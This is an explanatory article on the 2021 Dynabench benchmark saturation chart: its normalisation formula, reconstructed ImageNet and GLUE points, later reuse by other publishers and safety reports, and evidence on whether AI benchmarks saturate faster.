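# The Dynabench benchmark saturation figure (Kiela et al., 2021)

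## What does the 2021 figure show, and how were its curves calculated?

The Dynabench saturation figure is a line chart showing how quickly AI systems caught up with people on six well-known tests. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) put it on the first page of *Dynabench*, a paper about how researchers should test software that handles language. The nineteen authors worked at Facebook AI Research and seven other institutions, and the paper appeared in June 2021 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

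All six tests are benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed task, dataset and scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Every system is run on the same questions, so the scores can be ranked together. Many benchmarks also have a human baseline, which is the score that one particular study attributes to people. Kiela and colleagues use "saturation" for the point at which models reach that baseline, while some later writers use it to mean that the top models' scores have become too close to tell apart.

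### The six tests

- On MNIST, which dates from 1998, a program sees an image of a handwritten digit and has to name the digit.
- On Switchboard, a program transcribes telephone calls. Godfrey and Holliman (1993), in *Switchboard-1 Release 2*, catalogue about 2,400 conversations among 543 American speakers, which Texas Instruments recorded in 1990 and 1991.
- On ImageNet, a program sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The usual score is the top-5 error: the program offers five labels for each photograph, and the answer counts as wrong only if the correct label is not among the five.
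- On SQuAD 1.1, a program reads a passage from Wikipedia and answers a question by picking out a stretch of the text. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, had crowdworkers write more than 100,000 such questions. The score, called F1, measures how far the words of the program's answer overlap with those of the correct one.
- SQuAD 2.0 adds over 50,000 questions that the passage does not answer, which crowdworkers wrote to look like answerable ones, as *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) explains. A program now also has to recognise when there is no answer.
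- GLUE is a bundle of nine English sentence tasks, and the overall score is their average. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, included tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another.

### The chart and the claim it supports

The chart plots a normalised score against the year, with human level at zero. Every curve starts at minus one and crosses zero when a machine matches the human baseline for that test, so a steeper rise means that machines reached the baseline faster. Potts (2021), a co-author of the paper, showed the plot in an April talk, *Towards more meaningful benchmarks for natural language understanding*, on a slide headed "Benchmarks saturate faster than ever". In that version, the year labels run from 2000 to 2020 and the vertical scale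 from −1.0 to 0.2.

Kiela and colleagues make the same point in the first sentence of the 2021 paper, citing the chart for support. They write that machine learning models used to take decades to surpass estimates of human performance but now routinely do so "within just a few years for newer datasets".

Facebook launched Dynabench, the platform that the paper describes, on 24 September 2020. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) gave an earlier, numerical version of the claim, putting the time to human level at about 18 years for MNIST, about six for ImageNet and about one for GLUE. This is the time from a benchmark's starting point to the first machine result at or above its human baseline. The starting point is not always obvious. Six years for ImageNet fits a count from the dataset's release in 2009 to 2015, but counting from the first annual ImageNet competition in 2010 gives five.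 "Decades" in the 2021 paper can only refer to MNIST and Switchboard, since the other four tests date from 2009 or later.

### The formula

The caption of the 2021 figure gives two anchor points, "initial performance at minus one and human performance at zero", but no formula. The body of the paper has no table of the plotted results; its only table covers the questions that people had written on the Dynabench platform. The reference list has no entry for MNIST, ImageNet or Switchboard, so a reader cannot trace where those three curves begin. *Dynatask* (2022), a paper on building benchmark tasks, cites a source for each of the three, dated 1998, 2009 and 1992, but its account of saturation gives no starting scores for them.

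The calculation came out two years after the figure. In 2023 Kiela and three colleagues redrew the chart with newer tests in *Plotting Progress in AI*, a post on the blog of the company Contextual AI, and there they explained how they had scaled the results:

normalised score = (X − Human) / |Start − Human|

X is the result to plot, Human is the human baseline, and Start is the best score that existing methods achieved in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The numerator is the distance between the machine's result and the human baseline, and it is negative while the machine is behind. Dividing by the original gap between Start and Human expresses that distance as a share of the gap. A normalised score of −0.25 means that a quarter of the original gap remains, and +0.25 means that the machine leads by a quarter of it.

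The formula describes the 2023 plots, but it very probably describes the 2021 curves too. The 2023 plots lay new curves over the old figure, which would make little sense if the two used different scales. The caption also almost rules out another method, because the formula is the only linear rescaling that puts the start at minus one and the human baseline at zero. The caption does not define which result counts as "initial performance". The 2023 explanation is the best guide to that, though not a certain one.

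The explanation doesn't mention that error rates have to be subtracted from 100 before they go into the formula. The formula assumes that higher scores are better, but researchers usually report ImageNet and Switchboard results as error rates, where lower is better. The human baselines are error rates too. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), for example, reports a 5.9% error rate for professional transcribers on Switchboard calls, which converts to 94.1% accuracy. With raw error rates, the curve would be upside down, starting at plus one and falling below zero once a machine beats people.

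### Two reconstructions

The following calculations are reconstructions based on published results, mostly from the primary papers. Their outputs may differ slightly from the points Kiela and colleagues plotted.

GLUE is the easier case. Wang and colleagues tried a range of existing methods, and the best of them, a single network that they trained on all nine tasks together, averaged 70.0. Their paper has no human score for the nine tasks. That came a year later from Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, who hired crowdworkers, gave them 20 practice examples for each task, and took the majority vote of five workers on up to 500 questions per task. The result was 87.1. In between, in October 2018, Google researchers released the language model BERT, which scored 80.5 on the official GLUE leaderboard. So:

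(80.5 − 87.1) / |70.0 − 87.1| = −6.6 / 17.1 ≈ −0.39

BERT had closed about 61% of the gap roughly six months after the GLUE paper appeared. By 24 May 2019 the best system scored 83.9, or −0.19 on this scale, so the launch post's "about a year" for GLUE is approximate.

The results table in *BERT* (2018) lists an average of 82.1, which excludes one of the nine tasks, a pronoun test called WNLI. Using that number would place BERT at −0.29, but it would compare an average over eight tasks with a human average over nine.

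For ImageNet, the winning entry in the first competition, in 2010, had a top-5 error of 28.2%, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Russakovsky and colleagues estimated the human error at 5.1% in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, won the 2015 competition with an error of 3.57%. As accuracies these are 71.8, 94.9 and 96.43, which gives:

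(96.43 − 94.9) / |71.8 − 94.9| = 1.53 / 23.1 ≈ +0.07

This reconstruction is looser than the one for GLUE. The 28.2% belongs to a competition winner and not to a baseline in the paper that introduced the dataset, so the published curve may start from a different number. Still, the same arithmetic works for the other winners in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, and it gives a fair idea of the curve's shape:

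| Year | Winning system | Top-5 error | Accuracy | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | (before deep learning) | 28.2% | 71.8% | −1.00 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 83.6% | −0.49 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 93.3% | −0.07 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 96.43% | +0.07 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 97.75% | +0.12 |

Models actually passed the human figure slightly before the 2015 competition. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reports an error of 4.94%, which was, as far as its authors knew, the first published result better than the human figure. That is less than 0.01 above the human level on the normalised scale, which would be hard to see on the chart.

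### What the rescaling hides

Every curve rises from minus one to zero, regardless of the size of the initial gap between machine and human performance. That gap was 17.1 points on GLUE and about 23 on ImageNet. On SQuAD 1.1 it was 35.8, since the best model of Rajpurkar and colleagues scored 51.0 and humans scored 86.8. If a benchmark's makers try strong methods before release, they leave a smaller gap for others to close, but the chart does not show this.

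The choice of start also moves every later point. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* begins its account of SQuAD 1.1 at 67.75, in August 2016, and uses a human score of 91.22. One of the published systems in the *BERT* results table scored 85.8. Measured from 67.75, that system sits at −0.23. Measured from the original paper's 51.0, with the same human score, it sits at −0.13. The system has not changed, but in the second case it looks much closer to human level. (The human score on SQuAD 1.1 also differs between sources, which is part of a wider problem with human baselines.)

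The formula treats every point as equal, although the last few points before human level can be harder to gain than the first few. Between 2010 and 2012 the winning ImageNet error fell by 42%, from 28.2% to 16.4%, and the reconstructed curve rises by 0.51. Between 2014 and 2015 the error fell by 47%, from 6.7% to 3.57%, but the curve rises by only 0.14. The second advance is at least as large as the first if judged by the proportion of mistakes removed, but it is about a quarter of the size on the chart. A curve that flattens as it nears zero is therefore weak evidence that progress slowed.

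Finally, the same distance on the chart's shared scale represents a different change in score on each benchmark. A tenth of the scale is 1.7 points on GLUE and 2.3 points of accuracy on ImageNet. The GLUE score is an average over nine tasks that use accuracy, F1 and correlation coefficients, and it hides large differences among them. Nangia and Bowman found that BERT, at 80.5 overall, was already ahead of their crowdworkers on three of the nine tasks. On WNLI, people scored 95.9, while no system on the leaderboard had done better than the 65.1 scored by always guessing the most common answer. Two systems at −0.39 on different benchmarks are alike only in the share of the gap they have left to close. The chart can therefore be used to compare how long each gap took to close, but not how much ability closing it required.

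### What the authors took it to mean

Kiela and colleagues thought the progress in the chart was real, and credited it to more computing power, better algorithms and the benchmarks themselves, which gave researchers a common target. But they warned against concluding that the field had built models with human-like language ability, writing that "we are actually far from this goal". Models that beat the human baseline still failed on simple examples and in real use. The researchers attributed a substantial part of the problem to the tests, which "are not adequate proxies" for the abilities that researchers care about, because the datasets contain accidental statistical patterns and social biases that make them artificially easy.

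Meta AI's launch post gives examples of such patterns. In one language benchmark, the task is to work out how the second sentence in a pair relates to the first, but a model can do well while ignoring the first sentence. In tests where a program answers questions about pictures, "2" is often the right answer to "how many" questions.

Potts put the saturation chart in a part of the talk called "A golden age for NLU" (natural language understanding) and followed it with one called "A peek behind the curtain". The second part included a 2017 experiment in which Jia and Liang added a misleading sentence to SQuAD passages. One question asked which quarterback was 38 at a particular Super Bowl, and the correct answer was John Elway. After they added a sentence about a quarterback named Leland Stanford and a game with a different name, the model answered "Leland Stanford". The score of the system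 that had ranked first on the original questions fell from 81.1 to 39.4.

Better models and easier tests would both make the curves steeper, and a reader can't tell from the curves how much each contributed. The chart alone therefore doesn't make the case for Dynabench, where people write new questions to fool current models. The evidence that the tests were poor proxies came from experiments like Jia and Liang's.

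## Who has reused the figure, and what did they change?

The chart's creators, who wanted better tests, were the first to reuse it. Most later users wanted to show how fast AI was improving. Anyone who copied the chart alone left out the evidence that the tests were poor proxies.

### Researchers arguing for better tests

Potts showed the chart in a talk in April 2021, two months before the paper appeared, as one of a series of successes. Others were the IBM computer Watson winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and a program called QANTA beating the former champion Ken Jennings in 2015. The second part of the talk contrasted these successes with failures. Given the clue "Grasshoppers eat it", Watson had responded "What is kosher?" The misleading sentences that Jia and Liang added to SQuAD passages had changed the ranking of systems as well as their scores, with the leader dropping to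 fifth and the seventh-place system moving to first. Potts then presented DynaSent, a new dataset for judging whether a sentence is positive, negative or neutral, built partly on Dynabench.

A year later, four of the chart's authors and six other researchers put the trend into words in *Dynatask*, without the chart. They wrote that benchmarks had been "saturating with increasing speed". MNIST, Switchboard and ImageNet had taken "several years", while SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, had taken about one. ("Several years" is an odd description of MNIST, which Facebook's launch announcement had put at 18.)

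*Dynatask* also changed the argument, from the 2021 complaint that tests measured the wrong thing to the complaint that they saturate quickly and take a lot of work to replace. Its software lets a researcher set up a new benchmark task in minutes from a short configuration file, where earlier tasks on the platform had taken months of coding. Faster saturation was a reason to want such software, whether or not the models had the abilities the tests were named after. The passage on saturation leaves out the 2021 warning about models that beat the human baseline and still fail on simple examples.

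Also in 2022, the journal *Science* used the figure in Matthew Hutson's feature on AI benchmarks. The chart's makers cited the article in the 2023 post for Contextual AI as an example of how "key scientists and publications" had used the figure as "a quick way to demonstrate the accelerating progress in AI". They didn't object to this use, and set out to update the chart.

### The 2023 redrawing

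Kiela, Thrush, Ethayarajh and Singh called the old plot "hopelessly outdated" and its datasets "almost prehistoric". Language models had driven most of the recent progress, so they chose well-known tests for language models and added six curves:

- SuperGLUE is a set of language tasks that its makers meant to last longer than GLUE.
- HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a described scene.
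- MMLU consists of exam questions in many academic subjects.
- GSM8K consists of grade-school maths problems in words, each of which takes several steps of arithmetic.
- HumanEval asks for working code that solves a stated programming problem.
- BIG-Bench Hard is a selection of tasks from a larger collection, BIG-Bench, on which earlier models had done worse than people.

A later update plotted the newer language benchmarks in a separate chart, then overlaid their curves on the 2021 figure. By then, HellaSwag was "basically solved", and only BIG-Bench Hard was still far from solved.

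The redrawing complicated the original claim. According to Contextual AI, GLUE saturated within a year and SuperGLUE even faster, but later tests have "comparatively less steep curves, albeit slightly". The post attributes this to the much harder tests researchers made in response to the quick defeat of GLUE and SuperGLUE, and to a change in how they tested models. In the GLUE period, they usually trained a model on examples of a task before testing it on that task. After OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that a language model could pick up a task from examples in its prompt, researchers began to test models with only a few examples, or none. A model with less preparation should take longer to reach the human baseline.

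Both explanations are plausible, but the post doesn't separate their effects or measure the slopes. It makes a weaker claim, that the time from a benchmark's introduction to its solution is still very different from "what it was like before the AI revolution". That fits a contrast between two periods, but not the simpler reading of the 2021 chart, in which models solve each new benchmark faster than the last. This doesn't settle whether either pattern is real.

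The four authors kept their criticism of the tests when they redrew the chart. They open their post by saying that the ability to gauge AI "has never been worse", and they blame static benchmarks, whose questions do not change after release. They also point out that leaderboards claiming to report the same result had ranked language models quite differently, and that tiny changes in simple metrics can have large effects. The people who redrew the chart next used the data but left out most of the argument.

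### From tests to skills

Belan and Rao published *AI vs. Humans*, their version of the figure, on the infographics site Visual Capitalist on 25 August 2023. They set the starting point at 0% and human performance at 100%, and labelled the curves with the names of skills. The text of Voronoi's shorter copy begins with ChatGPT's "explosive rise" and concludes that AI has passed people "in quite a few areas" and looks set to do so in others. It has no warning about what the tests measure.

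Visual Capitalist's percentages show how much of the original gap to human performance a model has closed, so they are easy to misread as percentages of the human score. BERT appears at 61% on GLUE, although its score was 92% of the human one.

Our World in Data, a site that charts long-run global trends, published its version, *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*, on 2 April 2024. Its staff kept human performance at zero, changed the starting value from −1 to −100, and included all twelve tests. They replaced each test's name with a capability after reviewing the test's "primary focus".

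| Benchmark | Our World in Data's label | Belan and Rao's label | Year of human level, in Belan and Rao |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwriting recognition | Handwriting recognition | 2018 |
| Switchboard | Speech recognition | Speech recognition | 2017 |
| ImageNet | Image recognition | Image recognition | 2015 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Reading comprehension | Reading comprehension | 2018 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reading comprehension with unanswerable questions | Reading comprehension | 2018 |
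| GLUE | Language understanding | Language understanding | 2020 |
| SuperGLUE | Nuanced language interpretation | (not listed) | |
| HellaSwag | Predictive reasoning | Common sense completion | 2023 |
| MMLU | General knowledge tests | (not listed) | |
| GSM8K | Math problem-solving | Grade school math | N/A |
| HumanEval | Code generation | Code generation | N/A |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Complex reasoning | (not listed) | |

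The new labels make the chart readable for people who have never heard of SQuAD, which is presumably why both groups used them. But the labels name broader abilities than the tests measure. "Handwriting recognition" covers only single digits, "speech recognition" only American telephone calls, and "reading comprehension" only questions about Wikipedia passages. The labels also depend on who chose them, since the same HellaSwag scores appear as "predictive reasoning" on one site and "common sense completion" on the other. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, made the point that beating people on a test named after an ability is not the same as beating them at the ability.

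Some of the inflation was already in the benchmarks' names. The "LU" in GLUE stood for "language understanding", and Our World in Data's label "general knowledge tests" is more modest than MMLU's full name, Massive Multitask Language Understanding. The site also kept "test scores" in the chart's title and describes below the chart what each benchmark covers, though these descriptions leave out that models can pass the tests by exploiting accidental patterns.

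The dates in the last column don't quite match Kiela and colleagues' account. They wrote that GLUE, a 2018 benchmark, saturated within a year, but the table gives 2020. They put MNIST at 18 years, but the table's date of 2018 makes it 20. This is possibly because a chart with only a few results per test can't show exactly when a benchmark saturated.

The results are sparse in the early years. The metadata behind the other chart, Our World in Data's *Test scores of the AI relative to human performance* (2024), list every year with a result in the dataset. From 1998 to 2008, only 1998, 2002, 2003 and 2006 have any results, while every year from 2009 to 2023 has at least one. The Switchboard curve therefore starts no earlier than 1998, although *Dynatask* cites a 1992 paper for the recordings.

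The same metadata use the 2021 paper's title for the dataset but cite the 2023 post as the source. A reader who looks up the paper will find only half of the twelve curves. As of 3 December 2026, the data stopped at 2023, and Our World in Data had scheduled the next update for January 2027. The chart therefore leaves out three years in which language models improved a great deal.

*Science Says AI Isn't as Smart as You (Think)*, an essay in the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, presents "a well-known chart" with categories such as reading comprehension and speech recognition, very likely a version of this one. It gives the chart's "clear takeaway" as deep learning systems having overtaken people in many cognitive areas. The writer accepts the measurements but argues that people have embellished what they show. Potts, one of the chart's makers, had done the same in 2021. In this essay,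 the chart represents the optimistic view that the writer wants to correct.

Voronoi's *Comparing AI vs. Human Performance in Technical Tasks* also uses the figure's format, plotting eight benchmarks against human baselines under similar skill names, but takes its numbers from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index.

### The international safety reports

The most official publication to reuse the figure is the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (May 2024). The report grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, 75 experts contributed, and 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominated members of its advisory panel.

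Its writers worked from the 2021 paper rather than the 2023 redrawing. They kept the six original tests and added MMLU, the full BIG-Bench collection and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The caption also lists MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving, but gives no data source for it. The 2021 curves thus have two separate extensions, and MMLU is the only complete benchmark that both added. The caption doesn't explain how the writers placed the new tests on the old scale.

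The chart appears under a heading that says general-purpose AI "has advanced increasingly rapidly", and the caption describes it as showing "significant advancements in AI capabilities across different domains". Kiela and colleagues had used almost the same picture to introduce an argument that test scores overstate capabilities. The surrounding text in Bengio keeps a fairly full version of that argument, warning that benchmarks are "highly limited compared to real-world tasks", that models may rely on memorised patterns, and that developers have sometimes trained models on the test answers by accident. A policymaker who copies only the chart into a slide leaves these warnings out.

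The older curves also don't match the report's subject, general-purpose AI, which means systems that can do many kinds of task. They come largely from systems that researchers built for one task. A program that reads digits, for example, can't transcribe a telephone call. Putting its results on the same chart as GPT-4's suggests that a single technology passed harder and harder tests, and the May 2024 caption doesn't mention that the kind of system changed.

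The full edition of January 2025 kept the chart but addressed this problem in the caption, which says twice that some of the earlier results came from models that were not general-purpose. The caption also notes that the people recent models have surpassed are often experts. GLUE's baseline came from crowdworkers, so the human line means different things in different parts of the chart. The paragraph introducing the chart calls recent progress rapid but no longer says that it is speeding up. Its main example is MATH, on which scores rose from about 5% in 2021 to 94.8% three years later, and it adds that what such results mean for real-world tasks is often unclear.

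The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a different chart in its section on current capabilities. The data come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and run from April 2023 to November 2025. They cover programming (SWE-bench Verified), mathematics (MATH and FrontierMath) and science (GPQA Diamond), but none of the six tests from 2021. All the scores belong to general-purpose systems, so the earlier warning is no longer necessary, and the caption doesn't mention a human baseline. The criticism of tests has moved up into the section's key points, where the report describes an "evaluation gap" between how systems perform in tests and in real use. It also says that many common evaluations are outdated, narrow or affected by training on the test questions.

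## Are benchmarks really being beaten faster?

Kiela and colleagues made a claim about machine learning in general, but their chart has only six curves. Whether six curves can support the claim depends on the start and end dates used for each benchmark, and on how the six were chosen. The table subtracts each benchmark's starting year from the year Belan and Rao give for human-level performance.

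| Benchmark | Starting year | Year of human level | Time to human level | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1998 | 2018 | 20 years | About 18 years in Facebook's launch post |
| Switchboard | 1992 | 2017 | 25 years | 19 years if the clock starts in 1998 |
| ImageNet | 2009 | 2015 | 6 years | 5 years from the first competition |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 2016 | 2018 | 2 years | Depends on the scoring rule |
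| SQuAD 2.0 | 2018 | 2018 | Under 1 year | Models only "extremely close" in May 2019 |
| GLUE | 2018 | 2020 | 2 years | 13 to 18 months |

By these dates, the two benchmarks from the 1990s took 20 years or more to beat, and the three from 2016 onwards took two years or less. But the dates are less certain than they look.

### When did machines reach human level?

GLUE is the 2021 paper's clearest example of a benchmark being beaten quickly. Kiela and colleagues wrote that it "saturated within a year", but GLUE had no human baseline when it came out in April 2018. According to Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?*, GLUE co-creator Sam Bowman and a PhD student added human scores in February 2019, and a Microsoft system based on BERT beat them a few months later. Nangia and Bowman reported that the best system was still 3.2 points below the human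 score on 24 May 2019. By October, five systems ranked above it. GLUE therefore took between 13 and 18 months to reach human level. "Within a year" is correct only if counted from when the human scores were added, and Belan and Rao's date of 2020 is too late.

The level of the baseline is just as uncertain. Nangia and Bowman had good reason to call their estimate of human performance conservative. One GLUE task asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The models beat the crowdworkers on it by more than 12 points of F1, but the models had trained on 364,000 examples, while the workers had seen 20, along with instructions that Nangia and Bowman found hard to write. On a grammar task, the best model scored 65.4, only one point below the crowdworkers but well below the 71.3 that linguistics PhD students had scored in an earlier study.

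Published human scores differ for other benchmarks too. A Microsoft team put the human error rate on Switchboard at 5.9% in 2016, and an IBM team put it at 5.1% the next year. A program with a 5.5% error rate would be better than people by the first estimate and worse by the second.

SQuAD 1.1 has at least three human baselines. The human F1 score is 86.8 in the original paper and 91.22 in the AI Index. Business Insider credits Alibaba with outscoring people in 2018 with 82.44, which is lower than both. That score almost certainly counts only answers that match the correct one exactly. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, think the original human score was probably too low. SQuAD's creators scored one worker's answer to each question against the other workers' answers, so people lost marks for picking a sensible but slightly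 different stretch of text.

Declerck and colleagues found more problems in SuperGLUE, where machines led on six of the ten tasks. On almost all of the tasks, people had answered only a small sample of the questions given to the machines. For one set of yes/no questions, the sample was 100, or 3% of the test. Where their pay was known, it ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and the researchers suspect that low pay contributed to weak human scores. Some official answers were also wrong or ambiguous. One question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the official answer is "true", although the passage says that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo. A person who reads the passage carefully is marked wrong, while a model can learn patterns in such labels during training.

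Low pay, minimal instructions and bad labels all tend to lower the human score, so models match it sooner. These problems could make it falsely appear that benchmarks are being beaten faster only if they had become more common, and perhaps they had. Switchboard's 5.9% human error rate came from professional transcribers, while the human scores for GLUE and SQuAD came from crowdworkers. Six benchmarks are too few to estimate how much difference this made.

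Machine scores can also be misleadingly high. Melanie Mitchell gave four reasons for this in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* (2024), a reply to a headline in *Nature*. The model may have seen the test questions in training, or it may have seen very similar ones. It may rely on shortcuts, like a skin cancer classifier that treated a ruler in the photograph as a sign of malignancy. A high test score also may not predict real-world performance in machines as it does in people. The first two problems are more likely with recent language models, which train on huge amounts of web text, than with the digit-recognition models of 1998. Some of the newer benchmarks may therefore have been beaten early because their answers were already online.

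### When did the clock start?

Switchboard's curve shows how much the starting point can matter. In the Our World in Data series, it begins no earlier than 1998, so its "initial performance" can't be a result from 1992. The six years missing since 1992 are a quarter of Switchboard's time to human level.

A more serious problem is that machines reached human level on all six benchmarks at around the same time, between 2015 and 2020 in Belan and Rao's table. A benchmark's time to human level therefore depends mostly on when it was released. Suppose a single invention had brought machines to human level on all six on the last day of 2018. MNIST would have taken 20 years and GLUE less than one, and the chart would look much as it does now.

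Two of the language benchmarks, GLUE and SQuAD 2.0, appeared in 2018, just as the method that would beat them arrived. According to Quanta Magazine, several research groups worked out early that year how to train a whole network to predict words in a large body of text and then adapt it to a particular task. OpenAI's GPT used this method to take first place on GLUE in June with a score of 72.8, and BERT overtook it in October. A year later, nearly every system on the GLUE leaderboard was a version of BERT, and BERT-based models were also approaching human performance on SQuAD 2.0. Because the same method drove progress on both benchmarks, counting them as two separate cases of fast progress overstates the evidence.

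Models did improve rapidly in the 2010s, beating old and new benchmarks alike. But the six curves fit a burst of progress that beat many benchmarks at about the same time at least as well as they fit a trend in which each new benchmark is beaten faster than the last.

### Which benchmarks could appear on the chart?

By 2021, machines had reached human level on all six benchmarks. The paper calls them "popular benchmarks" and doesn't explain how the authors chose them. If they were chosen partly because machines had beaten them, the chart would show a speed-up even if there had been none.

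A 2021 chart could show a benchmark from 2018 as beaten only if it was beaten within three years, while a benchmark from 1998 had 23 years. A simple model illustrates the effect. In it, every benchmark takes a whole number of years from 1 to 20 to beat, with each number equally likely, regardless of when the benchmark was released.

| Year of release (invented data) | Longest time that could show by 2021 | Share beaten by 2021 | Average time among those beaten |
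|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 20 years | 100% | 10.5 years |
| 2009 | 12 years | 60% | 6.5 years |
| 2018 | 3 years | 15% | 2 years |

Benchmarks are equally hard to beat in every row, yet the average time to beat them falls from 10.5 years to 2. This is entirely because the average leaves out the 85% of 2018 benchmarks that nobody has beaten yet. A fair comparison would use the share of each year's benchmarks that were beaten within three years of release. That share is 15% for every year, which correctly shows no change.

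The missing group included MathQA, a 2019 set of mathematical word problems, and XTREME, a 2020 benchmark covering dozens of languages. Both predate the chart. In 2023, Declerck and colleagues found that people still outperformed models on both, by 87% to 54.2% on MathQA and by 8 points on XTREME. Including them would have added two slow curves to the chart alongside the fast ones.

The older benchmarks on the chart probably have the reverse problem. MNIST and Switchboard are famous partly because they stayed useful for so long. A 1990s benchmark that was beaten in two years would have had less time to become famous, so it would be less likely to appear on a 2021 chart of popular benchmarks.

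The 2023 redrawing partly addresses this objection because Contextual AI included some benchmarks that machines had not yet beaten. But it was still a selection of well-known benchmarks, and its newer curves are slightly flatter, when a steady speed-up would make them steeper.

### What do larger samples show?

Several studies cover dozens or thousands of benchmarks, which reduces the problem of hand-picked examples. None of them uses human-level performance as its threshold, so "saturation" means something different in each.

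The largest is by Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*. They collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision from the website Papers With Code. Only about half had results from three or more dates. For the 654 with enough data, they took the record score over time on each metric and sorted the 1,079 resulting curves by shape:

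- 460 curves rose fairly steadily.
- 378 rose early and then levelled off, which the researchers call saturation or stagnation.
- 241 stayed flat for a long time and then jumped.

The third group makes it hard to infer a trend from a few examples, because the time to beat such a benchmark depends on when the jump comes. Ott and colleagues also saw a slight cluster of large gains on language benchmarks around 2018 and 2019, which fits the arrival of GPT and BERT. In computer vision, they found patterns that "elude simple narratives".

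Their method can't test the 2021 claim directly. They had no human baselines for most benchmarks, so they measured each gain as a share of the distance between the first result and the last. A curve may level off because results hit a ceiling or because researchers lost interest in the benchmark. The data also stop in mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released.

Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, studied 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to present their models. They counted a benchmark as saturated once a model scored 80%, and 27 had passed that mark. Of the other 25, 15 dated from 2025, eight from 2024 and two from before 2023. Deveci and Ataman take this as a sign of "rapid saturation".

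The unsolved benchmarks are recent, which is good evidence that benchmarks don't last long, but not that their lifespans are getting shorter. Even if every benchmark had always taken exactly two years to reach 80%, the unsolved ones would all be less than two years old. Companies also shape the sample by choosing which benchmarks to report. Deveci and Ataman noticed that companies tend to drop a benchmark once their scores are high and report newer ones instead.

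The most careful definition comes from Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, who studied 60 text benchmarks. They left human baselines out on purpose, because these are often missing or inconsistent, and asked whether a benchmark can still tell the best models apart. Their saturation index is:

index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ is the best model's score, s₅ is the fifth-best model's score, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them, which measures how much that difference could vary by chance. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating, the researchers calculate SE as if a test of n questions had only √n. On a benchmark with 10,000 questions where the best model scores 90%, the index is about 0.02 if the fifth-best model scores 80%, and the benchmark still separates the two clearly. If the fifth-best model scores 89%, the index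 is about 0.95.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7. That count is less reliable than the ranking of the benchmarks. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions instead of its square root, the ranking barely changed, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The index can also be high when the top models are all stuck at a low score.

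Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant, but age and number of questions were the two most consistent predictors of saturation in a later analysis that combined many factors. Tests with more questions were less saturated.

The 42.9% can't show whether benchmarks are saturating faster than they used to, because all the figures come from a single snapshot. To tell, one would need to know what share of the older benchmarks had saturated when they were under two years old, and the study doesn't include that figure. The small difference between young and old benchmarks could mean that saturation has become faster, or that the old benchmarks still in use are the ones that were unusually hard to beat. Akhtar and colleagues say that future work should follow benchmarks over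 time.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which treats scores above 90% as saturation, points out that the set of benchmarks able to separate models keeps changing. This complicates any comparison across years.

### Do benchmarks now last only months?

Recent publications make stronger claims than the 2021 paper. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) states that the time it takes to beat a new benchmark is now "compressed to months", but does not measure it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says in its highlights that tests meant to last for years are "saturated in months", but later in the same chapter says that harder tests often stay useful for "only a few years".

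Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly models exceeded the target range of a new benchmark, *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*. They chose questions about everyday life in Taiwan so that seven models would score between 46.9% and 74.6%, and fixed that group of models on 24 August 2026. By 14 October, 22 of the 108 models on the leaderboard were above the range, and the best had 91.6%. Huang and colleagues estimate that the range lasted about six weeks, but the benchmark still separates models well, so it is not saturated in Akhtar and colleagues' sense. The six-week figure also depends partly on the choice of models. The original seven were all open-weight, and the top three places went to Google's Gemini models, which might have scored above the range from the start.

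There is better evidence that AI itself has been improving faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later results. Three of the measures showed a clear speed-up, which coincided with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and the fourth showed none. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and their scores rose roughly two to three times as fast as those of other models. The three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Faster progress should mean that models reach human level sooner on a benchmark of fixed difficulty. But benchmark makers respond by writing harder tests, so the time to human level need not fall.

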